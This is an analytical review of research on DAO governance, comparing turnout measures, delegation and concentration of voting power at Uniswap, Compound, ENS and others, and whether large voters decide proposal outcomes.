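Published turnout figures differ in large part because they use different denominators. *Blockchain Governance* measures votes as a share of total supply and covers on-chain votes at four DAOs up to December 2022.

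| DAO | Proposals | Average number of voters | Average share of total supply voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 130 | 121.8 | 3.2% |
| Uniswap | 29 | 773.3 | 4.6% |
| Lido | 149 | 6.5 | 5.6% |
| Compound | 141 | 72.0 | 7.7% |

Of the four DAOs, Uniswap had the most voters and Lido the fewest. But Lido's voters, who numbered fewer than seven, cast a larger share of the tokens than Uniswap's 773 did.

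Uniswap's 773 voters were about 0.2% of the addresses holding UNI in January 2023, but they voted with 4.6% of the total supply. Feichtinger and colleagues put turnout among delegated tokens at 20.9%. That agrees fairly well with the 4.6% figure, because about 20% of the supply was delegated in early 2022, and 20.9% of that is 4.2% of the supply.

Studies can differ even when they use the same denominator. *Blockchain Governance* reports that 7.7% of Compound's tokens took part, while *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) reports 11.2%. For Compound's delegated tokens, *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) found average turnout of 33.25%, close to Feichtinger and colleagues' 32.2%. But for Uniswap, Okutan and colleagues cite a rate of 31.4% from the conference version of Feichtinger's study, while the preprint gives 20.9%.

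Here are the main results side by side:

| Source | DAOs | Turnout as a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blockchain Governance* | 4 on Ethereum, to December 2022 | Total supply | 3.2% to 7.7% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Snapshot DAOs with complete holder data | Holders, possibly counting repeat voters several times | 5.33% |
| Feichtinger and colleagues | 20 on Ethereum, to January 2023 | Delegated tokens | 11.2% to 77.4%, mean about 41% |
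| *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* | Compound | Delegated tokens | 33.25% |
| Okutan and colleagues | 14 on the Internet Computer, to September 2024 | Locked voting power | 64.34% |

Average turnout also depends on which DAOs a study includes and how it weights them. Giving Strike the same weight as Uniswap raises the average, because small DAOs with few delegates often have high turnout. If a study pools all holders instead, the average depends mostly on the largest DAOs, where few holders vote.

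Several popular figures have no clear denominator or source. BlockEden.xyz's *We've Built Industrial-Grade Governance Infrastructure*, a thread on a blockchain company's forum, gives average turnout on Snapshot as about 17% of token holders. The company's *Tally Powers $10B+ in DAO Assets* gives the same 17% as turnout across major DAOs, then says that less than 10% of holders vote in most of them. Neither cites a source for the 17%. It would be more than three times the rate Ziegler and colleagues found if it is a share of holders, and more than twice the highest rate in *Blockchain Governance* if it is a share of total supply.

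BlockEden.xyz's *5-12% DAO Voting Participation in 2026* reports that median turnout is 5% to 12% of eligible tokens and attributes the figure to an "ACM DAO Governance Review", without giving an author, date or link. The range is plausible for tokens, since it overlaps with the measured shares of total supply. The thread also concludes that 88% to 95% of holders never vote, which does not follow, because a few large holders can cast 12% of the tokens while more than 99% of holders abstain.

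An average of about 20% also appears in the trade press. Forkast attributes it to "a recent report on DAO governance" without naming the report, and Noda (2026), in *The DAO Governance Crisis*, repeats the figure without saying what it is a percentage of. The figure is close to the preprint's 20.9% for Uniswap, but neither article connects the two.

### Large holders abstain too

Most people who vote have few tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues found that 88% of the votes cast at Uniswap carried less than 10 UNI of voting power, and 47% carried less than one. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* also found that most of Compound's voters hold few tokens. But there are so many small holders that those who vote are a tiny share of the group.

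Delegates with more voting power vote more often, so turnout is higher when researchers count voting power instead of people. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest that these delegates vote more because voting costs them less per token, and because they either own many tokens themselves or feel responsible for the people who delegated to them.

Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, tested whether people with more voting power voted more often in 100 DAOs formed between 2019 and 2023. They drew the sample from 2,391 DAOs to cover different types, treasury sizes and voting methods. For each voter, they compared average voting power with the number of proposals voted on. Larger voters took part more often in many of the DAOs, including 1inch, Arbitrum, Gnosis and SushiSwap, but less often in four, including PeopleDAO and PartyDAO. The comparison uses voting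 records, so it leaves out holders who never voted, and the study doesn't report average turnout.

Sharma and colleagues also found that voting power was more unequal in DAOs whose tokens people can trade on a market, and less unequal in social, research and sports DAOs than in investment and infrastructure ones. They conclude that DAOs where more small holders vote are more decentralized. This is partly true by definition, since some of their measures multiply a voter's tokens by how often that person votes. Their regression results are also hard to rely on. They call the effect of a token market on a DAO's average Gini coefficient significant but report a p-value of 0.807, when researchers usually require less than 0.05. They call its effect on the current Gini coefficient insignificant but report a p-value below 0.001. The two p-values may have been swapped.

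Token turnout is low mainly because large holders rarely vote. In Feichtinger and colleagues' data, which leave out smart contracts and exchanges, 30 addresses owned more than half of Uniswap's tokens. Turnout among these tokens would have been above 50% if those 30 alone had delegated and voted. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on DAOs, reports that people with enough power to change a result rarely use it, and that exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase have never voted with the tokens they hold.

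### Turnout depends on the proposal

Turnout also varies a good deal between proposals in the same DAO, which Feichtinger and colleagues take as a sign that interest depends on what is proposed. At Compound, where the average proposal drew 72 voters, one proposal drew 579 and another 404.

It is hard to tell whether people vote more on contested proposals, because there are few of them. According to *Blockchain Governance*, almost all on-chain votes pass by a large margin because unpopular ideas fail in the earlier polls. These predictable results give holders another reason not to vote. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that all but one of 48 DAOs with large treasuries show a running count during the vote. People who can see that their side is winning may decide not to vote.

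Expecting a proposal to fail can also keep its opponents from voting. In July 2024, Compound's voters considered three versions of a hostile proposal, and the number of votes against it fell with each version. The third version passed, and Pahari and colleagues suggest that opponents had expected it to fail like the first two.

### Fees keep small voters away

The average vote at Compound cost $7.88 in transaction fees, according to a study that Okutan and colleagues cite. That is most of the $10 that the small holder in the last section's example would gain from a vote certain to decide the result.

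*The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* found that people cast fewer votes at Aave, Compound and Uniswap when Ethereum transaction fees were high. It warns that attackers could exploit this by submitting a proposal when fees are high. The correlation does not prove that fees caused people to abstain, because fees also rise when the market is busy, and holders may then have other things to do.

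Uniswap holds a free poll on a proposal before the on-chain vote, which voters pay to take part in. Pahari and colleagues found that more people voted in the polls, but far more tokens were used in the on-chain votes. They suggest that free voting lets small holders take part, while large holders may not bother with a poll that isn't binding. Some proposals never get past the poll, so the two stages don't cover all the same proposals.

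Fees also affect delegation. ENS's delegation requirement took effect in November 2021, when fees were unusually high. Feichtinger and colleagues put the total cost of ENS's governance transactions at about $3.5 million in their text and $6.5 million in their table, most of it for these delegations. They estimate that having delegates vote for many holders at once saved enough in fees to roughly make up for the cost.

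### Has turnout fallen?

Several studies report that turnout has declined. Balietti and colleagues write that the share of eligible voters who vote has fallen over time, to 1% to 2% in the latest votes analyzed. Okutan and colleagues cite a study of nine finance DAOs on Ethereum in which typically fewer than 1% of holders voted and the higher turnout of the first months did not last. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* also finds a decline at Compound, measured by delegated tokens, and suggests that early turnout was high because only a few people had tokens.

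Turnout as a share of holders can fall even if nobody stops voting. When a DAO's tokens spread from its founders and investors to thousands of traders, the number of holders grows much faster than the number of voters. Airdrop hunters, who open many addresses in the hope of receiving free tokens, add to the effect. Feichtinger and colleagues found a sudden rise in Uniswap delegations from new addresses with very few tokens between November 29 and December 1, 2022, and suspect that one or more such hunters owned the addresses. Any of these addresses that delegated to themselves also count as delegates, which lowers turnout among delegates.

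More recent votes at Uniswap show no clear decline in the share of tokens voted. The on-chain average up to December 2022 was 4.6% of total supply. The March 2025 poll reached about 6%, and the December 2025 vote on burning tokens and redirecting fees reached 12.5%. The May 2026 poll on taking back the treasury's delegated votes drew about 18 million votes, or 2% of the UNI left after the burn. With so few votes to compare, the differences may have more to do with the proposals than with any trend. The number of voters may have fallen, since the March 2025 poll had 253 voters, while the earlier on-chain votes averaged 773 even though they cost a fee.

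Okutan and colleagues found that turnout in all 14 Internet Computer DAOs they studied was higher at the end of the study than at launch. At OpenChat, a chat app, it rose from 52.4% in January 2024 to 71.4% in September. They followed the oldest DAO for only 20 months.

### Shareholders vote far more often

Fritsch and colleagues found that, on average, less than 10% of all tokens, or 15% of those in circulation, were used to vote at Compound and Uniswap. They compare this with turnout of about 70% at US companies' shareholder meetings. Balietti and colleagues put corporate turnout at 70% to 80%, compared with the 6.3% that Cong and colleagues found in DAOs.

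The difference in turnout doesn't necessarily mean that the average shareholder cares more than the average token holder. Corporate turnout counts shares, and professional funds own most of the shares in large US companies and vote them as part of their job. Small private investors vote much less. *We've Built Industrial-Grade Governance Infrastructure* puts their turnout at about 30%, again without a source, which would still be far higher than the share of small token holders who vote.

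The rules also make voting easier for shareholders than for token holders. Shareholders can vote without first delegating to themselves, and US brokers must pass voting materials on to customers whose shares they hold. Someone who keeps tokens on an exchange usually has to withdraw them, pay a fee and delegate, all before voting opens.

### Why holders say they abstain

There is little direct evidence about holders' reasons for voting or not voting. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) lists the effects of personal characteristics, voting rules and efforts to mobilize voters as open questions. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) describes an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, who interviewed ten DAO participants and used the interviews to decide how to measure decentralization. People who already take part can't explain why others don't. Event Horizon, a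 project that offers AI delegates, has interviewed its own users, who are also unlikely to be typical of inactive holders.

The ENS users who voted without having any voting power were probably confused rather than apathetic. The link between fees and turnout suggests that others find voting too expensive. Neither confusion nor cost explains why so many large holders abstain, since they could easily afford the fee and have the most to gain.

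Legal risk may also discourage voting. The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO and argued that everyone who had voted in it was liable for its violations. *Blockchain Governance* reports that the case frightened DAO participants but does not seem to have discouraged voting elsewhere. The study did not compare turnout before and after the lawsuit, so this is only an impression.

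## Delegation records: who holds the voting power

In most large DAOs, only delegated tokens can vote on-chain, so delegates hold the voting power. Fritsch and colleagues measured how few delegates it took to control Compound, Uniswap and ENS on March 1, 2022. They used The Graph, a service that indexes blockchain data, to collect data on each DAO's token holders, delegates, proposals and votes since November 2019, and ranked the delegates by voting power. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Johnnatan Messias and Ayae Ide made the same count from Ethereum's full records up to June 19, 2025.

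| DAO | Delegates, March 2022 | Delegates needed for a majority, March 2022 | Delegates needed for a majority, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 1,766 | 8 | 13 |
| Uniswap | 5,784 | 11 | 16 |
| ENS | 11,597 | 18 | 1 |

A majority here means more than half of the delegated votes. Voting power in Compound and Uniswap became slightly less concentrated over the three years, though a group of 13 or 16 could still hold a majority.

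Fritsch and colleagues had already seen the Nakamoto coefficient rise before 2022, while the Gini coefficient seemed to rise as well. The first trend suggests less concentration and the second more, but both can happen at once when many small delegates join. Suppose two delegates hold 60 and 40 votes, which gives a Nakamoto coefficient of 1 and a Gini of 0.1. If four delegates later hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 votes and 96 newcomers hold almost none, the Nakamoto coefficient rises to 2 and the Gini to 0.96. Uniswap gained many such newcomers, going from 5,784 delegates in March 2022 to 27,805 in January 2023.

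### The single delegate with half of ENS's votes

ENS seems to have gone from 18 delegates to one, probably because of an emergency measure. In *A hidden threat to ENS*, the governance research team blockful describes a weakness it found in March 2024. The treasury was worth more than all delegated ENS tokens, so an attacker could have bought enough tokens to outvote every delegate and then taken the treasury at a profit. In response, contributors delegated 4.18 million ENS to a smart contract that can only vote "against". Any one of five people can make it vote. According to blockful, this doubled the number of delegated tokens overnight, so one address had about half of them.

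Messias and Ide don't identify the address behind their figure, but the numbers are consistent with it being the contract. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, counted about 4.08 million delegated ENS on September 1, 2025. That is less than the contract alone had received, so the contract's backers must have withdrawn at least some of their tokens by then. If everyone else had delegated about 4.08 million in June, the contract would have held 4.18 million of 8.26 million votes, or 50.6%.

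The contract could defeat any proposal but never pass one. According to ENS's documentation, the people who control it also sit on the DAO's Security Council, which can cancel harmful proposals. The coefficient was therefore 1 because a few trusted people had a veto, rather than because thousands of ENS holders had chosen the same delegate.

In June 2026, one address again held about half of ENS's votes, this time because Nick Johnson, the founder of ENS Labs, the company that develops the service, had delegated his own tokens to himself. He did so to support the company's plan to hand control of the treasury to a five-seat foundation board. Lefteris Karapetsas, a delegate who opposed the plan, wrote that Johnson was "essentially becoming the DAO", according to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Delegates Call Foundation Proposal a Governance Attack as Johnson Self-Delegates*.

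The Defiant's *ENS Co-Founder Proposes Delegating 5M ENS Tokens to Reform DAO Governance* estimates Johnson's holding at 3.26 million ENS and reports that he used it to block renewal of the Security Council. The final count on Tally (2026) was 3.86 million votes against renewal and 1.14 million in favor. Without Johnson's tokens, about 600,000 votes would have opposed renewal, and it would have passed.

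Johnson's voting power came entirely from tokens he owned, which were only about 3% of all ENS tokens. He could control the DAO with so few because hardly anyone else had delegated. Minutes from a DAO working group, *MetaGov Working Group* (2025), report that about 10% of the circulating supply was delegated, and many delegates were inactive.

*An Introduction on the Decentralized State of ENS DAO*, a post on the DAO's forum, mistakenly applies a figure from a study of many DAOs to ENS when it says the top 10% of ENS voters hold 76.2% of the voting power.

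### Most delegators choose themselves

Messias and Ide also mapped who delegates to whom in five DAOs. Each point on their map is an address, and each arrow is a delegation. An arrow from a point back to itself is a self-delegation. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

| DAO | Delegations | Share that are self-delegations | Most delegations to one delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
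| Uniswap | 49,635 | 92% | 454 |
| Compound | 15,052 | 83% | 344 |
| Aave | 6,259 | 77% | 357 |
| Nouns | 964 | 64% | 18 |
| ENS | 114,467 | 29% | 6,614 |

In Uniswap, fewer than 4,000 addresses have delegated to someone else. In ENS, nearly 82,000 have, probably because recipients of its free tokens had to delegate. Delegations to others form many small clusters, each around one delegate. The venture capital firms a16z and Polychain are at the center of some of the largest clusters in Compound, as are a16z and the developer Andre Cronje in Uniswap.

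Self-delegation can make support look more evenly spread than it is. In Uniswap, the Gini coefficient for the number of delegators per delegate is 0.08, because nearly every delegate has exactly one delegator, usually themselves. When Messias and Ide counted only delegates with more than one delegator, the coefficient rose to 0.71.

These figures are counts of addresses, so someone with a tenth of a token counts as much as a fund with a million. Fritsch and colleagues looked at votes instead. They call delegates who get at least half of their votes from one address single holder delegates, and the rest community delegates. Community delegates had about 60% of the delegated votes in ENS but less than 10% in Compound and Uniswap. They conclude that Compound and Uniswap resemble shareholder meetings, where large investors represent their own interests, while ENS is more like a community.

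However, a delegate whose votes all come from one holder doesn't always own the tokens. Some owners keep their tokens at one address and vote from another, which is effectively self-delegation. Others delegate a large block of votes to an independent person. The second-largest Uniswap delegate in 2022 had almost 12.8 million UNI from a single address and had never voted. The records can't show whether this was an owner with two addresses or an independent delegate who never used the votes.

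The firm a16z had delegated over half of its voting power in Compound and Uniswap, according to Brett Falk and colleagues in *Blockchain Governance*. About half of these delegations went to university blockchain clubs, about a quarter to startups and a fifth to nonprofit organizations. A student club that gets most of its votes from a16z counts as a single holder delegate, although the club decides how to vote.

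### Does delegation concentrate power?

Showing that delegation concentrates power requires a baseline. Messias and Ide use token ownership and conclude that delegation amplifies inequality, but their figures are mixed. In Compound, 19 holders had half of the token supply, while only 13 delegates had half of the delegated votes. In Uniswap, at most eight holders had half the supply, while it took 16 delegates to reach a majority. The Uniswap figure for holders may include the treasury, which Pahari and colleagues estimate at 37% of all UNI and which is not an ordinary voter.

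Fritsch and colleagues found in 2022 that votes were slightly less unequal among delegates than tokens were among holders. But the Gini for delegates leaves out everyone who has no votes. If $n$ delegates have a Gini of $G$ and the DAO has $N$ holders, counting the holders without votes gives

$$G' = 1 - \frac{n}{N}(1 - G)$$

For ENS, this is 1 − (11,597 ÷ 57,511) × (1 − 0.908), or 0.981. The formula treats every delegate as a holder, which is only roughly true.

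| Gini coefficient, March 2022 | Compound | Uniswap | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens among holders | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Votes among delegates | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.908 |
| Votes among all holders, calculated | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.981 |

Votes are therefore distributed more unequally than tokens when everyone is included. This doesn't show that delegation causes the difference, because most people with no votes never delegated to anyone. It would be better to compare the current distribution of votes with what it would be if delegators could not delegate to others.

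Suppose Ana owns 20 of a DAO's 100 tokens, Ben and Cara own 10 each, and 60 other people own one each. Ana, Ben and Cara vote with their own tokens. Twenty of the small holders delegate to Dan, who is also a small holder, and the other 39 do nothing.

| Situation | Votes available | Largest voter's share | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 owners vote | 100 | 20% | 14 |
| The 20 delegators vote for themselves | 61 | 33% | 3 |
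| The 20 delegate to Dan | 61 | 34% | 2 |
| The 20 stay home | 41 | 49% | 2 |

Apathy has the largest effect in this example. The coefficient drops from 14 to 3 because 39 people do nothing, before anyone has delegated to Dan. Delegation concentrates power a little more if his 20 delegators would otherwise have voted, but if they would not have, it cuts Ana's share from 49% to 33%.

The right comparison probably depends on the owner's size. Most small holders don't vote even when voting is free, so the 82,000 ENS addresses that delegated to someone else probably added votes that nobody would otherwise have cast. A firm like a16z would have voted anyway, so when it delegates half its votes to clubs and startups, it spreads out power it would have used itself.

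This works only if the delegates are independent. The firm's published policy is to keep a delegation in place for at least six months, even if the delegate votes against the firm's views. Falk and colleagues describe a February 2023 vote on launching the Uniswap exchange on the BNB blockchain using Wormhole, a service that carries messages between blockchains. The firm had invested in LayerZero, a rival service, and voted against the proposal. Several of its delegates, mostly university clubs, voted in favor, and the proposal passed.

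Pahari and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of delegation across many DAOs. For 48 public DAOs on Ethereum with large treasuries and recent votes, they compared the share of voting power held by the ten largest wallets with and without delegation. In 20% of the DAOs, that share was at least five percentage points higher with delegation. The largest difference, 19.5 points, was at Gitcoin, which had the same delegation requirement as ENS. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, the difference was negligible. The comparison seems to assume that people who delegate would otherwise vote themselves, so it probably overstates how much delegation concentrates power among small holders.

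The ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs. Delegation may add to this concentration in some DAOs, but unequal ownership accounts for much of it.

### Tokens that never reach a voter

Most tokens can't be used to vote because their owners haven't registered them. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 36 require owners to register their tokens before voting, which at Compound and Uniswap means delegating them. On average, owners had registered only 21% of outstanding tokens, not counting those in the treasury or those that founders or investors can't sell yet. Only four DAOs had more than half registered. Two of these, Nouns and DxDAO, register tokens automatically, and another, Nexus Mutual, checks people's identity before they can own any.

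| DAO | Outstanding tokens, share of issued | Registered tokens, share of issued | Registered, share of outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | 62.9% | 19.2% | 31% |
| Compound | 94.8% | 19.2% | 20% |
| ENS | 36.8% | 4.1% | 11% |

Some of the missing tokens are on exchanges and in lending services, where owners keep them to trade or earn interest. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending services held more tokens than were registered to vote. The exchange Binance registered its customers' UNI to vote in 2022, but after a public outcry it withdrew the registration and called it a mistake. Pahari and colleagues suggest letting an exchange divide its votes among its customers, much as stockbrokers can now pass voting rights on to shareholders. This would help only customers who want to vote.

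Fifteen of the DAOs also require owners to stake (lock up) their tokens before voting. This protects against attackers who buy tokens, vote for something harmful, then immediately sell. Pahari and colleagues found no such attack on a DAO with staking. But staking can concentrate votes far more than ordinary delegation does.

Curve, a token exchange, pays a share of its profits to people who lock their tokens for up to four years. Many owners want the profits without the lock, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them, renews the lock and takes a fee. The owners get a substitute token that pays most of the profits and can be sold at any time, while Convex gets the votes. Convex had 53% of the voting power in Curve and 46% in Frax, and similar intermediaries had 57% in Angle and 65% in Balancer.

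The owners gave up their votes to get something else, so their choice is weak evidence of whether they trusted Convex to vote well. Unlike delegators, they can't take their votes back and can only sell the substitute token, often at a large discount. These figures may still understate how many people decide, because an intermediary can poll its own token holders before voting, and then many people may decide how it uses its 53%.

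### Three or four voters are often enough

The people who could control a DAO do not always vote, and it takes even fewer people to make up a majority of the votes cast. Falk and colleagues counted the smallest group of voters who together cast at least half the votes on a proposal. They call this group the minimal quorum, which is unrelated to the quorum a DAO's rules require. In the on-chain votes of Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap up to December 2022, the three or four largest voters usually cast at least half the votes.

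Uniswap averaged 773 voters per proposal, so more than 750 could typically have not voted without changing who held the majority. The 11 or 16 Uniswap delegates counted earlier held a majority of all delegated votes, whether or not they were cast.

Falk and colleagues then tried to identify the voters behind the addresses, using ENS names, Compound's own records and a public list that links addresses to social media profiles. At Compound, the company Gauntlet was in the minimal quorum for 66 of about 140 proposals, the fund Polychain Capital for 61, Compound's founder Robert Leshner for 53 and a16z for 44. At Uniswap, a16z and the university clubs were each in the minimal quorum for about half of the proposals. Most of Lido's large voters were anonymous.

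Some of these voters had more than one interest in the result. Gauntlet sold risk analysis to Compound and Aave while voting as a delegate for token holders. Others had invested in the projects whose rules they were voting on. Most proposals passed by wide margins, so a voter with a large enough stake to be in the group did not necessarily change the result.

Falk and colleagues also estimated how much an outsider would have had to spend on tokens to change each result, assuming everyone else voted as before. For most proposals, the estimate was hundreds of millions of dollars, even though a handful of insiders who agreed could decide nearly everything.

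### Counting voters who act together

Whether these insiders do agree matters as much as how many there are. Ten delegates who always vote alike have the same effect as one, but the Gini and Nakamoto coefficients treat them as ten. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure called voting-bloc entropy to correct this, and Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, developed it further. The method sorts token holders into blocs with similar interests and then measures how evenly the tokens are divided among the blocs. In its simplest version, only the largest bloc counts:

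$$\text{VBE} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{tokens held by the largest bloc}}{\text{all tokens}}\right)$$

The result is 0 if the largest bloc has all the tokens, 1 if it has half, and 2 if it has a quarter, so a higher number means less concentration. An owner who splits tokens among a hundred addresses doesn't change the result, because addresses with the same interests belong to the same bloc.

Fábrega and colleagues treat people who don't care about the outcome as one bloc, the "inactivity whale" (a whale is a very large holder). They prove that delegation by these people cannot increase concentration as long as no delegate's bloc ends up larger than the inactive bloc was at the start. In the example with Dan, the 59 small holders who don't vote themselves are the largest bloc, which gives 0.76. After 20 of them delegate to him, the largest bloc has 39 tokens, and the result rises to 1.36.

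This is the main theoretical argument that delegation spreads power, but the condition in the proof is weak. Suppose inactive holders own 80% of a DAO's tokens and delegate 75% of all tokens to one person. The largest bloc shrinks from 80% to 75%, so power is more spread out by this measure, although one person can now decide every vote. It's misleading to treat inactive holders like a delegate, because they have no common plan and never outvote anyone. Fábrega and colleagues themselves warn that delegation may centralize a DAO if one delegate gets an overwhelming share.

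Still, the inactive bloc matters because it gives the remaining voters more power. Fábrega and colleagues describe a DAO where half the tokens don't vote and the smaller voters favor a proposal two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can then defeat it.

Pahari and colleagues argue that their data contradict the theory, because delegated power was more concentrated than direct power. The two results are compatible. The theorem assumes that delegators were inactive, while Pahari and colleagues seem to assume that those delegators would have voted. The disagreement is about what people would do without delegation, which neither study observed.

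Fábrega and colleagues estimated holders' interests from voting records because those interests can't be observed directly. For each DAO, they took ten proposals at a time and used a standard algorithm to sort voters into three groups with similar records. They chose three because voters can usually vote yes, no or abstain. The measure averaged 0.99 for Optimism, which corresponds to a largest bloc with about 50% of the tokens, 0.74 for Uniswap (about 60%) and 0.54 for Aave (about 69%). They caution that the measure can't be used to compare DAOs directly.

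One test used Uniswap's two rounds of voting, a free poll followed by a binding vote. The poll is supposed to build agreement, so the binding vote should show larger blocs. It did: binding votes scored 0.66 and polls 0.78, and a lower score means larger blocs. However, the polls also eliminate unpopular proposals, and different people vote in the two rounds, so the difference doesn't prove that the same voters came to agree with one another.

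The method also doesn't distinguish agreement from coordination. If nearly everyone supports a routine security fix, they all look like one bloc. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving less weight to such popular proposals, which would help, but someone has to decide which proposals are routine. The fixed number of groups also limits the result, because with three groups the largest must have at least a third of the tokens, however diverse the voters are.

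### Do delegates represent the people who chose them?

Concentrated power might matter less if delegates voted as their delegators wanted. Messias and Ide report in their abstract that delegations are often misaligned with what token holders say they care about, but they don't test this in the rest of the study.

The researchers collected forum discussions from 14 DAOs and linked some of the writers to blockchain addresses. They used a language model to extract keywords from 15,259 posts by 391 people, then grouped these people by interest, such as finance or the technical work of ENS. They never compare delegators' interests with their delegates' votes, which would be the test of whether the two align.

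The sample is also wrong for that purpose. Messias and Ide identified the writers by matching forum names with delegate profiles on Tally's voting site, so they studied people who receive or seek votes, but the question is about people who delegate their votes to others. They describe five interest groups but give sizes for only four, which already add up to 391.

Messias and Ide also blame the way Tally presents delegates. Its site ranks them by voting power by default, though users can sort them by number of delegators or in random order. They argue that newcomers are most likely to notice the delegates at the top, whose lead then grows. This would be a real-world case of the popularity effect that Gölz and colleagues modeled. Messias and Ide cite research on how product rankings affect sales at Amazon, but they did not test whether Tally's ranking changed anyone's choice.

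Their own data suggest that delegate rankings have a limited effect on some DAOs. In Uniswap, 92% of delegations are self-delegations, which no list of delegates influenced. Large owners like a16z choose delegates by their own criteria. Rankings could matter more in ENS, where most people delegated to someone else, but many of them chose a delegate when they claimed their tokens and may never have seen Tally's list.

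Reputation is another explanation. Messias and Ide cite a study of Uniswap by Bongaerts and colleagues, which found that delegates linked to major venture capital firms received a disproportionate share of delegations, and that those whose earlier proposals had succeeded tended to attract more. Such delegates would probably rank near the top anyway, so reputation could explain both their high position and their growing number of votes. Tally could separate the effects of ranking and reputation by showing some visitors the random order and others the ranking, then comparing whom they choose.

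## Proposal records: what large voters do to outcomes

Concentrated voting power matters most to other members if large voters use it to get results the others don't want. Most vote counts show little sign of such conflict. In *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2024) examined 2,988 Snapshot proposals from 216 DAOs, made up of the most-voted quarter of each DAO's proposals. The winning option received 84.4% of the votes on average, and at least 99.1% in half of the proposals. Voters approved 97.5% of the proposals from proposal managers, who have permission to run a DAO's Snapshot page and probably belong to its core team.

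Margins are just as wide in Decentraland, a virtual world whose users own its land and vote on its rules. *Is DAO Governance Fostering Democracy?* (Peña-Calvin, Duenas-Cid and Ahmed, 2025) covers all 2,547 proposals that closed there between May 2021 and June 2024. The winning option received 86.7% of the voting power on average, and 354 proposals (13.9%) were unanimous.

### Why the margins are so wide

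Members may simply agree with one another. At Decentraland, the winning option had the support of 75.8% of voters, counting each person once, so large voters were usually on the same side as most other voters.

Unpopular ideas may also fail before the final vote. Boardroom's *Decentraland Scrutinizes Its Vote Power Distribution* describes three rounds of voting with rising thresholds. A poll needs 500,000 units of voting power to become a draft, a draft needs 1 million to become a governance proposal, and a governance proposal needs 6 million to pass. But Peña-Calvin and colleagues counted every closed proposal, which probably includes the early polls. Those polls had passed no earlier vote, so earlier rounds of voting can't explain why the polls' margins were also wide, although forum discussion may have discouraged some weak ideas.

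Another possibility is that opponents don't vote because they expect to lose. The finance professor Jan Bena raised this in comments on the study by Cong and colleagues. His slides (Bena, 2025), which share the study's title, *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, show a Compound vote in which large holders voted early and settled the result, which discouraged others from taking part. In a contested vote, people kept voting throughout. If opponents don't vote, the final count overstates agreement. Bena gives only a few examples, so it is unclear how often this happens.

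One voter can also produce a wide margin. In 2022, the DAO of Solend, a lending service on the Solana blockchain, voted to take over the account of a very large borrower whose losses could have bankrupted the service. The proposal passed by over 1.1 million votes to 30,000, according to an analysis by the research firm Chainalysis reported in GamesBeat. More than a million of the votes in favor came from a single user, and without them the proposal would have missed its quorum.

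### When one voter can change the result

Fritsch and colleagues adapted two measures of power from Kling and colleagues' study of the Pirate Party. A delegate has *potential* voting power on a proposal if voting the other way would have changed the result, and *exercised* voting power if not voting at all would have changed it.

Suppose a proposal passes by 60 votes to 40. The table shows what four of the voters could have done.

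| Voter | If they switch sides | If they don't vote | Potential power | Exercised power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 25 votes for | 35 to 65, fails | 35 to 40, fails | Yes | Yes |
| Ben, 15 votes for | 45 to 55, fails | 45 to 40, passes | Yes | No |
| Dan, 5 votes for | 55 to 45, passes | 55 to 40, passes | No | No |
| Cara, 30 votes against | 90 to 10, passes | 60 to 10, passes | No | No |

Cara has the most votes but no power by either measure, because she was on the losing side. For a voter on the winning side with $v$ votes, in a simple majority vote won by a margin of $m$:

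$$\text{potential power if } v > \frac{m}{2}, \qquad \text{exercised power if } v > m$$

Switching sides takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so it changes the margin twice as much as not voting.

Nick Johnson exercised power in this sense when his tokens blocked renewal of ENS's Security Council in 2026.

Large delegates rarely decided outcomes in the 84 Compound and 10 Uniswap proposals up to March 2022 that Fritsch and colleagues analyzed. At Compound, four of the largest delegates had most of the potential power to change results, and one of them could have changed 5 of the 9 results that delegate voted on. But the power they actually exercised was far smaller, and the same was true of large delegates at Uniswap. Small delegates had power mainly in two very close votes, one in each DAO.

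Cong and colleagues' averages fit this pattern. If the winning option gets 84.4% of the votes and one other option gets the rest, a voter on the winning side needs more than 34.4% of the votes to reverse the result by switching, and more than 68.8%, the full margin, to reverse it by not voting. The largest voter had 37.5% on average, enough for potential power but not exercised power. In a typical proposal the largest voter would lack even potential power, because the median winning share was 99.1% and the largest voter's median share was 31.2%. These comparisons are rough because the averages come from different proposals and some had more than two options.

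The two measures probably understate what large voters do. They don't account for quorum, so they miss cases where a proposal would have fallen short of votes without a particular delegate. At Solend, removing the large user's roughly 1 million votes leaves about 100,000 in favor and 30,000 against, so the user counts as having exercised no power, even though the vote would have failed for lack of quorum. The measures also test one delegate at a time. If three delegates who agree hold 30 votes each and win 90 to 10, none of them counts as having exercised power, although together they decided the vote.

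### Large and small voters usually agree

Fritsch and colleagues also divided the delegates on each proposal into a large group, made up of the biggest delegates who together held at least 90% of the votes, and a small group, made up of the rest. The two groups preferred different results on only 6 of 84 Compound proposals and one Uniswap proposal. On the Uniswap proposal, large delegates cast 50.5% of their votes in favor, and small delegates cast 34.5%.

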